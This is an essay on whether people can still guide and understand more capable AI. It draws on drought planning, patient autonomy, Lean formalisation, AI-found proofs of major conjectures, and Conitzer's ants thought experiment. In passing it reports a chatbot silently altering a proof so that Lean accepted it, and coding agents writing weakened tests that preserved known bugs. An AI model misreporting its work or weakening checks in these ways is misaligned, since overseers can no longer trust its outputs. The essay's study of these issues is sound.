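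A model's prediction of a decision also can't replace the decision, just as a perfectly accurate opinion poll doesn't elect a mayor. If the AI builds the plan that the town would have voted for, the pipes may be the same as if there had been a vote, but the residents haven't decided anything.

The AI might also predict that the resident, who opposes the plan today, would support it if she spent an evening with the maps. Starting work based on that prediction would override her current opinion in favour of one she might have had. If the AI shows her the maps and waits, she can change her own mind before the digging starts.

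## What does turning abstract reasoning into concrete cases add?

A person could also help an AI by concretising, which means turning an abstract claim, goal or argument into specific cases, examples or predictions. This doesn't have to supply a new fact or preference, and doing it well might not require knowing more than the AI, since one simple case can expose a mistake in a long argument that the adviser could never have written.

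### What a concrete case can do

One use of concrete cases is to clarify a vague goal. Suppose a town tells an AI to share water fairly during a drought. Asking whether a family of five should get the same amount as a man living alone shows that the town still needs to define "fairly".

A case can also refute a general claim. In the memoir *Surely You're Joking*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes listening to mathematicians at Princeton explain their theorems. As they listed the conditions, he imagined an object that met them all. He pictured a set as a ball, then changed its colour or gave it hair as they added conditions. If the theorem didn't hold for the "hairy green ball thing", he declared it false. Sometimes the mathematicians replied that they had forgotten to mention a condition. In those cases the theorem was true, but the example had exposed a gap in how they stated it.

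Feynman also tells a story about a prediction that could fail. A professional painter insisted that mixing red and white paint gives yellow. Feynman expected pink, so he bought red and white paint for the painter to mix. The painter kept mixing, but the paint stayed pink. He then mentioned that he used to add a little tube of yellow.

Concrete cases let outsiders judge a dispute even if they can't follow the arguments. In the restaurant dispute, the owner had backed the painter, who had been painting all his life, but he changed sides once he saw the pink paint.

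The same thing happens in advanced mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, the claim that if a rule built from polynomials passes a certain test, another polynomial rule can undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the company's Claude Fable model. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short program that lets readers check it themselves. The AI helped produce the concrete example, and people used it to judge the result.

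Concrete examples can also mislead. Mathematicians once told Feynman that you could cut an orange into a finite number of pieces and reassemble them into something as big as the sun. Feynman said this was impossible because nobody can cut an orange more finely than its atoms. The mathematicians had meant an idealised solid with no atoms, so using an orange as the example changed the question.

### A patient who refuses treatment

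Suppose a hospital instructs an AI to respect people's autonomy. Most patients say what they want and the AI arranges it. Then a woman arrives delirious with a serious infection. She believes the nurses are poisoning her and refuses antibiotics. She will probably die without them, but her mind will probably clear within days if she gets them.

The AI could follow the choice she is making now or the one she would make with a clear mind. Both are reasonable readings of "respect people's autonomy", but they require opposite actions.

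Medical ethics tends to support the second reading. According to *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, the standard view is that doctors should honour a decision if it is autonomous enough, and may otherwise overrule it in the patient's presumed best interest. The usual test covers understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. The delirious woman can state a choice, but she doesn't appreciate her situation. In *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, a Swedish psychiatrist describes a psychotic patient who refuses medicine but will want it once he is better.

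Changing the details shows where the two readings conflict:

| The woman's situation | Follow her present choice | Follow her clear-minded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delirious and refusing, but has always accepted antibiotics | Don't treat | Treat |
| Delirious and refusing, and refused them in writing last year | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| Delirious and accepting, but refused them in writing last year | Treat | Don't treat |
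| Clear-minded and refusing | Don't treat | Don't treat |

The readings conflict only when she is delirious and her present choice differs from her earlier wishes. An AI could treat ordinary patients for years without anyone finding out which reading it followed.

If the hospital chooses the clear-minded reading, more cases will test it. Suppose the antibiotics clear her mind and she still refuses the rest of the course. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, which covers patients who refuse ambulance care, advises crews to respect a patient's choice once she regains the capacity to decide, so the AI should stop. Dementia is harder because the patient's mind may never clear. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* includes a patient with severe cognitive deficits who had earlier said things that matched the refusal. If nobody had remembered those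 statements, an AI handling that case would have had much less evidence of what the patient wanted.

An AI that has read the medical literature could invent all these patients without help. But learning more about infections wouldn't help it discover what the hospital meant. If the hospital never considered the question, somebody with authority has to choose an interpretation. The AI can use the case to work out what to ask, but the person who answers is acting as its principal.

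### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they write a question in a form a computer can check. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. It doesn't check whether the definitions express the question people meant to ask.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, has collected 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean and corrected 291 that missed their intended meaning. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 1. But in Lean every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, all zero beyond its highest-power term, and zero is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been true simply because there were none.

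Trying the definition on 3x + 1 would have exposed the mistake. The project therefore encourages contributors to prove that each new definition gives the right result in familiar cases, and these tests and other basic facts make up over a third of the collection. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof also helps by regularly trying to prove and disprove the statements. People who inspect its results mostly find errors in the statements.

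A translation error is more dangerous when it makes a statement easier to prove, because Lean will accept the proof. An error that makes the statement false is easier to catch, since a failed proof may alert people to it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, has a maximum. This becomes false if the translator forgets to say that the set must contain something. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19% of an AI's translations changed the meaning in some way. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that didn't match their sources, but only three of those weakened the claim.

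Sometimes the original question is flawed. Problem 728 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems was trivial as written because it omitted some conditions. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), AI first solved one version, though nobody was sure it was the intended one. People on the website's forum then agreed on what the problem was meant to be, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. People told the AI which question to answer, but a better AI might have worked that out from Erdős's papers.

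The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had a similar ambiguity. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that this solved the official problem as written, but not the version many experts had in mind. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. OpenAI's formal statement was nearly identical to one already in *Formal Conjectures*, so the disagreement was about the problem itself, not its translation into formal language.

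A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written argument beside it is right, either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot quietly used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who tries x = 0 can see that the written proof is wrong, because the original expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1.

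Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as well. One estimate in the written version requires four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest Lean counterpart requires five. They don't claim the written proof is wrong, and the theorem stands.

Software has the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specification many times to match the behaviour they wanted.

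### Do people know more about particular cases?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner would always lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper might know that a certain steamer is about to sail half empty, a detail that national statistics would leave out. By the same reasoning, a nurse who knows her ward might think of a case that a very clever AI would miss.

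In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a psychiatrist describes an elderly man who refused painkillers on religious grounds, which raised the question of whether a psychotic illness was affecting his decision. The psychiatrist looked into the man's personal history and learned that he had been staunchly religious all his life. Knowing more about psychosis in general would not have answered that question.

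But an AI could learn the same thing by reading the man's records or asking his family. Ambulance crews already give some written orders priority over relatives' wishes. Sensors can report on pipes and ships, and if an AI doubts what a painter says, it can mix the paint itself. Hayek gives a good reason to think an AI needs local facts, but he doesn't show that a human adviser has to supply them.

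The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed to a different limit when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. Concrete cases help to draw out this tacit knowledge, which otherwise seems hard to use as advice. A nurse who can't define confusion may still know which of two patients is confused, and a resident who can't define a fair water bill can point to an unfair one.

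Machines can learn from such examples too. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that neural networks can distinguish cats from dogs and beat chess grandmasters, but that nobody can work out their reasons from the numbers inside them. The networks seem to have tacit knowledge of their own. An AI that saw enough of the nurse's judgements could probably learn to make them without her, as long as the patients stayed similar.

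Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That doesn't give people an advantage, because nobody has shown that people can resolve every ambiguity either.

### When AI makes up its own examples

Language models sometimes reason better when they invent an example before answering. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested this on school and competition mathematics. On the school problems, GPT-4.1 got 48.8% right without an example and 57.9% when it first invented and solved a similar problem. When it was given an example it had written separately, it got 49.1%.

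GPT-4o gained more from inventing examples than from being given them. When it received the same examples ready-made, it kept about half the gain on school problems and almost none on competition problems. But these results come from older models answering without step-by-step reasoning. With such reasoning, the gain from inventing an example shrank to about one percentage point in the two models tested. Today's best models usually reason step by step, so inventing examples may help them little.

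Developers can also train models to turn abstract reasoning into concrete cases. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), one model invents problems and another learns by solving them, without human-written examples. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to play something like Feynman's game. The researchers removed one condition from each of a set of proven theorems and asked the models for a counterexample to the new claim. The trained model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher than the strongest rival's.

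Programmers turn abstract reasoning into concrete cases when they write tests, each of which specifies what a program should do in a particular case. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 software projects and had three AI agents write new ones. They then planted small bugs in the programs to see which tests would catch them. On average, all three agents' tests caught more bugs than the human-written tests, although on large projects those by OpenAI's Codex only matched them. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote over seven times as many as people had, and each covered about a quarter as many lines of code as a human-written test.

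The agents still made mistakes about what the right answer was. Pasternak and colleagues found tests with wrong or weakened expectations in 11% of 675 Codex runs. Some of these tests preserved behaviour the agent had recognised as an error. A person who knows what the program is for could correct these mistakes.

More tests don't always produce better work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted four late-2025 models to write more or fewer new test files while fixing 500 software problems. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13, which could easily have been chance.

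These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to advise AI by specialising in concrete examples. If a model gains more from inventing an example than from receiving one, the specialist may contribute little beyond asking for examples, which a standing instruction can do. When Pasternak and colleagues gave Codex a prompt that warned it about its usual failures, most measures of its tests improved without a person checking each test. People can still help when they know what a program, question or instruction is supposed to achieve, but the people who know this are the ones responsible for it. The hospital's AI, for example, would learn more from the people who told it to respect autonomy than from an expert in inventing patient cases.

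## Can people interpret results that machines produced?

People who have nothing left to teach an AI might still explain its results to one another. Ted Chiang imagined this job in *Catching crumbs from the table* (Nature, 2000), a short story written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. "Metahumans", people with genetically enhanced intelligence, now do all the original research and share it through a digital link to the brain that ordinary people can't use. The journal has not received an original paper in 25 years. It prints translations of metahuman findings, and even the most brilliant humans find these translations puzzling.

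Some human scientists have quit, and the rest have become interpreters. They decipher the translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance with a detector they don't fully understand either. Progress is slow, and experiments have only recently confirmed one interpretation of genetics papers that are ten years old.

Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europe. The editorial replies that humans aren't competing with metahumans, so being slow does them no harm. It argues that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that science is a vital part of human culture. People might also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary person to metahuman intelligence.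 The editorial claims this possibility alone justifies interpreting metahuman research.

That last argument is weaker if the machines answer questions. Chiang's scientists have to search for the treatment themselves because they can barely communicate with metahumans. Someone with a helpful AI could ask for the treatment without understanding any of the science. The other arguments are about what interpretation does for people, and the closest thing to a real test of them came in mathematics in 2026.

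### Why digestion became the bottleneck

In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao divided mathematical research into generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means turning it into something the field understands and can use (Dahlgren, 2026, *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*). He compared these stages to gathering food, cleaning it and cooking it. He predicted that mathematicians would stop counting an undigested proof as a solution, just as people don't count raw ingredients as a meal.

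*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes how AI has sped up generating proofs, which used to be the slow part, while proof checkers such as Lean have sped up verifying them. Digesting a proof still depends on the attention of a few specialists, who have to explain it clearly, referee it and publish it. Later mathematicians may then find a better proof, connect the result to related ones and put it in the textbooks. Tao calls this final step canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable part of the process.

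On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once. If each one took four specialists three weeks to digest, all of them would take about 90 person-years. Specialists can work in parallel, but only a few people are qualified to read each proof, and AI companies released more results in November.

Poor writing slows readers down further. Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI-written mathematics nearly flawless, but complains that it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ideas, or even obscures them. One of OpenAI's 377 results proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. On the evening of the release, she told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the paper was so badly written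 that it was "impossible to read it without AI help" (*The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson, 2026).

Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two properties of a key part of the construction, and the model assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper. AI was helping people understand the proof within hours, though knowing what to ask required a specialist.

### A proof that people have explained

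A month later AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Quantum computers can solve some problems after reading far less of the input than an ordinary computer needs to. The theorem limits this advantage for yes-or-no questions about random data, where an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without reading exponentially more. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean then checked the proof.

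Four researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) to explain the original proof to other specialists. They divide the argument into four main steps and relate each one to earlier work. They leave out the fine-tuning that gives the original its best numerical bounds, so their version proves a weaker result but makes the main ideas easier to see.

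The explanation is dated 7 November, the day after Swayne's report, but the work probably took weeks. The startup gave the four researchers the proof directly, and Aaronson had known about it for several weeks before the announcement, as he writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The four had already proved a special case, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), so they knew the problem well. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, but they don't specify in their note how much of the explaining the models did.

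Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believes the proof because Lean has certified it and human experts have gone through it and understood it. So even in this successful case, most people who accept the theorem rely on a few people to interpret the proof.

### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, in a simple version, is about how many prime numbers (numbers with no divisors except 1 and themselves) there are up to any number *n*. Suppose each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis implies that the true count never differs from the expected count by much more than the square root of *n*. Up to one million, for example, the expected count is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The gap of 129 is well below the square root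 of a million, which is 1,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He released 17.4 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians usually take months to check a claim of this importance, but this time they took about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks with the help of Claude Code, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) show that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by that afternoon. An independently written checker accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

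A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the same code, and would probably understand very little of it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages and called his earlier figure of more than 250,000 a joke. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*.

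Volunteers have begun to map the proof. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) reduces it to three steps. The first, and by far the hardest, shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a bound across very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that one kind of exception to the hypothesis would push the sums above that bound, so no such exception exists. The third rules out every other exception, because each would have a mirror image of the kind already ruled out.

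Other maps rely heavily on software. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* uses a program to assign each file to a field of mathematics, and the program's choice matches a language model's about half the time. Zador generated the map in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* automatically and warns readers that he is not a mathematician. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But it may well contain new connections between existing fields. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) calls finding these connections "the extraction problem", because nobody knows where in the code they are.

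Mathematicians may never read most of the machine's proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become much shorter and plans to write it up properly. Landymore also describes a rival proof, less than 1,000 pages long, by a person who had worked on the problem for over a decade and rushed out the result after Alpöge's announcement. If the rival proof is correct, people might learn from it why the Riemann hypothesis is true and largely ignore the machine's.

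### What makes a machine's proof easier to explain

The Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December, too new to be a fair test of human interpreters. The team that explained the Aaronson–Ambainis proof had a private head start. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

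A fairer comparison is with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that OpenAI proved as part of its October release. It allows exceptions to the full hypothesis but limits how far they can deviate from it. Number theorists had worked through the proof within about two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

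In both quick cases, the machine's proof was close to work that its interpreters had already done, which helps explain their speed. Interpretation may get harder if AI keeps building on its own results, because later proofs may depend on earlier ones that nobody has understood, and there may be no specialist who already knows much of the argument. Dahlgren is more optimistic, and points out that chess experts find most moves by Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, quite standard. But experts can see Stockfish's moves without seeing the search behind them, and in mathematics the reasoning is what people want to understand.

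### What mathematicians are afraid of losing

The mathematician Timothy Gowers worries that the mathematical literature could grow enormously without any community of experts sharing an understanding of it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him comparing this to largely forgotten areas of mathematics, which survive only in old papers that "nobody reads any more".

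Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left, and the field died. In 1994 he wrote that he had thought people wanted answers, but they wanted "personal understanding" even more. A machine that proves theorems much faster than Thurston did might have the same effect on many fields at once.

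In the summer of 2026, before the biggest results arrived, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious about the future of the field because they were less established. Training them may also become harder, because AI is becoming able to solve the tractable problems that supervisors have traditionally given graduate students to develop their research skills.

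It takes years to train someone who can read a proof like the ones above. If many of today's students leave the field, there could be too few human interpreters even if interpretation is still valuable. Dahlgren expects the opposite, because digesting a result requires expert knowledge, and AI companies that want people to understand their results may create more jobs for mathematicians.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

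The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make another objection to unreadable proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and pass on. They think this is part of what justifies believing a theorem, because anyone who understands a proof can, in principle, check it without taking somebody's word for it.

Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had accepted a proof of it would be relying on trust. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already have to trust one another outside their own specialities, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Lean also has a good record. In November, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had, although bugs had once let Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1.

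De Toffoli and Duede make a better case about what proofs are for than about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Thurston made a similar point about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Its proof relied on a massive computer calculation, and he thought people disliked it mainly because they still wanted to understand the result, not because they doubted it.

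Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result until its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that until then mathematicians should regard the proof as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard the Aaronson–Ambainis proof probably passes and the Riemann proof does not yet, although both theorems are true. The rule would give human interpreters plenty of work, but only because mathematicians had decided to require it.

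### The case for keeping human mathematicians

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives three reasons in *Math after AI* for thinking human mathematicians will still matter. The first is education, which has long been one of their main jobs. Barak wants people to keep control of their own future, and thinks they will need to be better educated as AI becomes more powerful.

The second is curiosity. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found any warlike use for number theory or relativity, and expected that to remain true for many years. Number theory now underlies much of cryptography, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. Barak concludes that it would be unwise to replace curious people with artificial scholars any time soon. Even if the artificial scholars were just as good, their work might take decades to pay off, so nobody could quickly confirm that they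 were. This is a sensible argument for keeping mathematics departments open for now, but a weaker one for a permanent human role. AI could also investigate questions that have no obvious use, and people could eventually judge from its record how well it had chosen them.

Barak's third reason is that he expects people to keep understanding what AI produces, because better abstractions have always let them compress what they know. Undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant scientists many years to develop. People may not follow every step of future proofs, just as they don't check a computer's multiplication today. But Barak expects AI to do much of the compressing, which suggests that people would read explanations of results more than write them.

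In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, asks what mathematicians should do if there were no environmental or ethical objections to language models. He opposes using today's models on both grounds. Following Thurston, he answers that mathematicians' real purpose is to produce human understanding, and that they should get credit for it. This protects their role from an AI that only proves theorems, but not from one that explains theorems better than they can.

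### Could AI become the better explainer?

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to very soon become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do," which includes explaining mathematics. Tao complains about current AI writing but expects it to improve considerably if AI keeps getting better at research.

Stan Letovsky, who studied automated program understanding in the 1980s, proposes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter, provided that readers already know the concepts it uses. An AI could shorten its own proofs by searching through equivalent versions, replacing each repeated pattern with a single definition, and using familiar theorems where possible. Because a computer can measure length, the AI could do this without asking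 anyone whether the result makes sense.

Length is an imperfect measure because an AI could make a proof very short by inventing concepts that no person knows, which the reader would then have to learn. Letovsky allows that other criteria may matter too. Tao adds that an explanation can be too polished. When human authors find a step difficult, their writing usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and this warns readers to slow down. AI may remove these signs and make hard steps look routine.

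As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. By struggling through Bourgain's papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought the papers out. An AI could mark the difficult steps for readers, and could learn which steps those are by watching where readers get stuck. It is harder to see how it could teach readers what Tao learned by struggling without letting them struggle too, though a good tutor, human or machine, can withhold the answer.

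AI already helps mathematicians find and understand existing mathematics. The graduate student Vasiliy Neckrasov told Understanding AI that he once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether a technique applied to his research, and that AI now directs him to the parts he needs. The mathematician Matt Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that AI has helped him understand ideas that interest him. He expects mathematicians to become facilitators and curators of knowledge, and hopes that people will still need them to explain new results.

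The mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find any answer and explain it. He thinks a mathematician there would be thrilled and would keep asking questions until everything made sense. If the guides are machines, however, the mathematicians are there only to learn, and nobody needs a human interpreter.

### What the human interpreter adds

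Interpreters can prevent people from misunderstanding a correct result. After AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 social media followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem ruled out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and others had already expected not to exist. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. Lean could not have caught Domingos's mistake, because the proof was correct and he had misunderstood what it meant. But a good AI explainer could have corrected him as easily as Aaronson did. AI is also starting to help check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, so people can't count on remaining more accurate at that either.

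Trust is a better reason to want a human interpreter, at least for now. Claude helped find the Riemann proof, and Claude Code helped Sutherland check it, but checkers written by other people determined whether it was correct. Explanations have no such independent checker. If Claude also explained the proof to everyone, the same misunderstanding could run through the whole account without anyone noticing. A specialist can provide a separate check by working through the argument without help, but even an eminent one adds almost nothing by repeating what Claude said.

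A rival company's model, rather than a person, could provide the independent check by criticising Claude's explanation, though models tend to share more mistakes with one another than with people. Readers may also trust human interpreters more if they have a stake in the outcome. In the water example, the woman who explains to her neighbours why the park has to be dug up is losing the park too. An AI might explain the hydraulics better, but it would not have to live beside the trench. Her loss gives the neighbours a reason to believe that she isn't hiding something from them, though she could still be wrong.

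AI could probably do much of the teaching. It can answer the same question twenty times and invent a new example for each student, though human teachers may still be better at persuading a discouraged student to continue. Tao wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians, because producing correct homework does not teach anyone to think. His argument is a reason for students to do the work themselves, whether a person or an AI teaches them. Universities will also need people who understand the subject well enough to notice when an AI tutor teaches it badly.

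Interpreting machine results might also improve AI. Tao notes that current models owe much of their success to training data containing theories that people developed and reworked over centuries. Letovsky cites work suggesting that well-chosen concepts make new proofs easier to find. Interpreting the Riemann proof could therefore help AI as well as people. But this would give people a lasting role only if they remained better than AI at choosing concepts. If AI can organise its own discoveries, it might use concepts that are convenient for machines and leave people to make their own translations, much as Chiang's metahumans do.

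An AI can explain a proof to people, but they still have to understand it themselves, and for many mathematicians that understanding is most of the point. Baker thinks they mainly value the sense of illumination that comes with a new theorem or theory, and the community in which they share it. His colleague Josephine Yu enjoys reading papers partly because she marvels at the human brains that produced the ideas. She compares AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band, which she wouldn't buy. Even an excellent AI explainer wouldn't give her what she misses, which is a person behind the ideas.

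Pleasure is a good reason to keep doing mathematics, just as people still play chess, but it gives others little reason to pay for it. Barak's point about control gives the public a stake too. If people are to approve or reject what an AI proposes, some of them have to understand it themselves. An AI could explain it to them, but they would need to know enough to tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

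## How far can translation bridge a gap in understanding?

People can judge an explanation only if they have, or can learn, the concepts it uses. The resident at the end of the water main can follow a discussion of pipes and pressure, but a superintelligent AI might also consider options that no human language has words for. To get her advice on those, it would need a way to translate them into terms she can judge, and then to work out what her answer implies for plans she could never have imagined.

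### People who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to follow them. Nobody can give a direct example of the problem, because any option a person can describe is within human understanding. Conitzer therefore puts humans in the superintelligence's place. He imagines that they somehow exist to do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and has them write memoirs about it.

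In one memoir the humans do only tasks that ants understand, building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters, so they never develop science. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do. In another memoir the humans study freely and discover that a fungus causes the disease, but they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they never make an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

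Other humans may only pass on information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though knowing where a predator is doesn't always help an ant escape. They can't explain infectious disease to the ants at all. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions, which could help people only as far as they could understand and act on the answers.

The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. It has given up asking the ants about difficult matters and instead tries to infer what they would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has an answer, since an ant that could consider such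 a trip would be a very different creature. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them, and the ants would be supplying evidence rather than advice.

Conitzer concludes that guidance can fail even when the helper is obedient, because the adviser's concepts don't fit the available options. But the memoirs leave out an arrangement that would solve some of these problems, in which the ants give instructions about results and leave the methods to the humans. An ant can't understand how an antifungal works, but it may be able to want fewer ants to die, and the humans could then make the drug. Ants can also object to being eaten without knowing what a farm is, so they could veto a scheme from another memoir in which the humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies for the satisfaction of killing them.

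In the same way, the resident could advise on a plan whose chemistry she can't follow, if someone tells her truthfully what it would do to her water, her bill and the park. This requires much less translation than explaining a mathematical proof to her would.

Asking about results stops working when the results are unfamiliar, as they are for the ants in the spaceship. A plan for the town might have an effect that the resident would care about deeply if she understood it, but that nobody can describe to her. Refusing every unfamiliar effect would be safer, but it could also rule out effects that people would have wanted. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans are never allowed to alter an ant hill, so the ants can't settle on other planets even if they would have liked to.

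### Are people really like ants?

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a smaller gap in mind. A superintelligent AI might understand each subject only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations of people could working together. In that case, people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help.

Conitzer also considers AI that is far superior only in certain abilities, such as speed or engineering, and AI that imitates people extremely well but understands little. People could correct either kind where its understanding was weak. An AI could also surpass people intellectually in every way and still lack access to what human experience is like. Conitzer finds AI with vastly superior but uneven abilities more realistic than AI that is slightly better at everything. Humans appeared very recently, so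 he thinks they are unlikely to be close to the limit of intelligence already.

A better reason for optimism is that people can extend their understanding without changing their brains. Unlike ants, they can coin a word, write it down and teach it to the next generation. They can also use notation and computers to work with ideas they can't hold in their heads. A person in 1600 had never heard of bacteria, but with a microscope and a patient teacher could have learned enough in an afternoon to form a sensible opinion about boiling water before drinking it. A superintelligent AI might be the best teacher people have ever had.

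Conitzer takes this argument more seriously, but points out that it works only if nothing important is permanently beyond human brains. He offers quantum physics as a possible counterexample, since people still have no good intuitive grasp of it after a century. That example seems weaker than he suggests. Physicists who find quantum mechanics baffling can still calculate with it, and engineers use it to design lasers. Somebody could give good advice about whether to build a laser without any intuition for the physics.

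Time may be a more serious obstacle. Suppose a decision depends on twenty subjects, and each takes a lifetime to understand. Twenty experts could cover them all, but each would have to trust the other nineteen, and the AI would have to wait decades. Even in a small-gap world, where people could learn any particular thing the AI knows, they could still be unable to keep up with its decisions.

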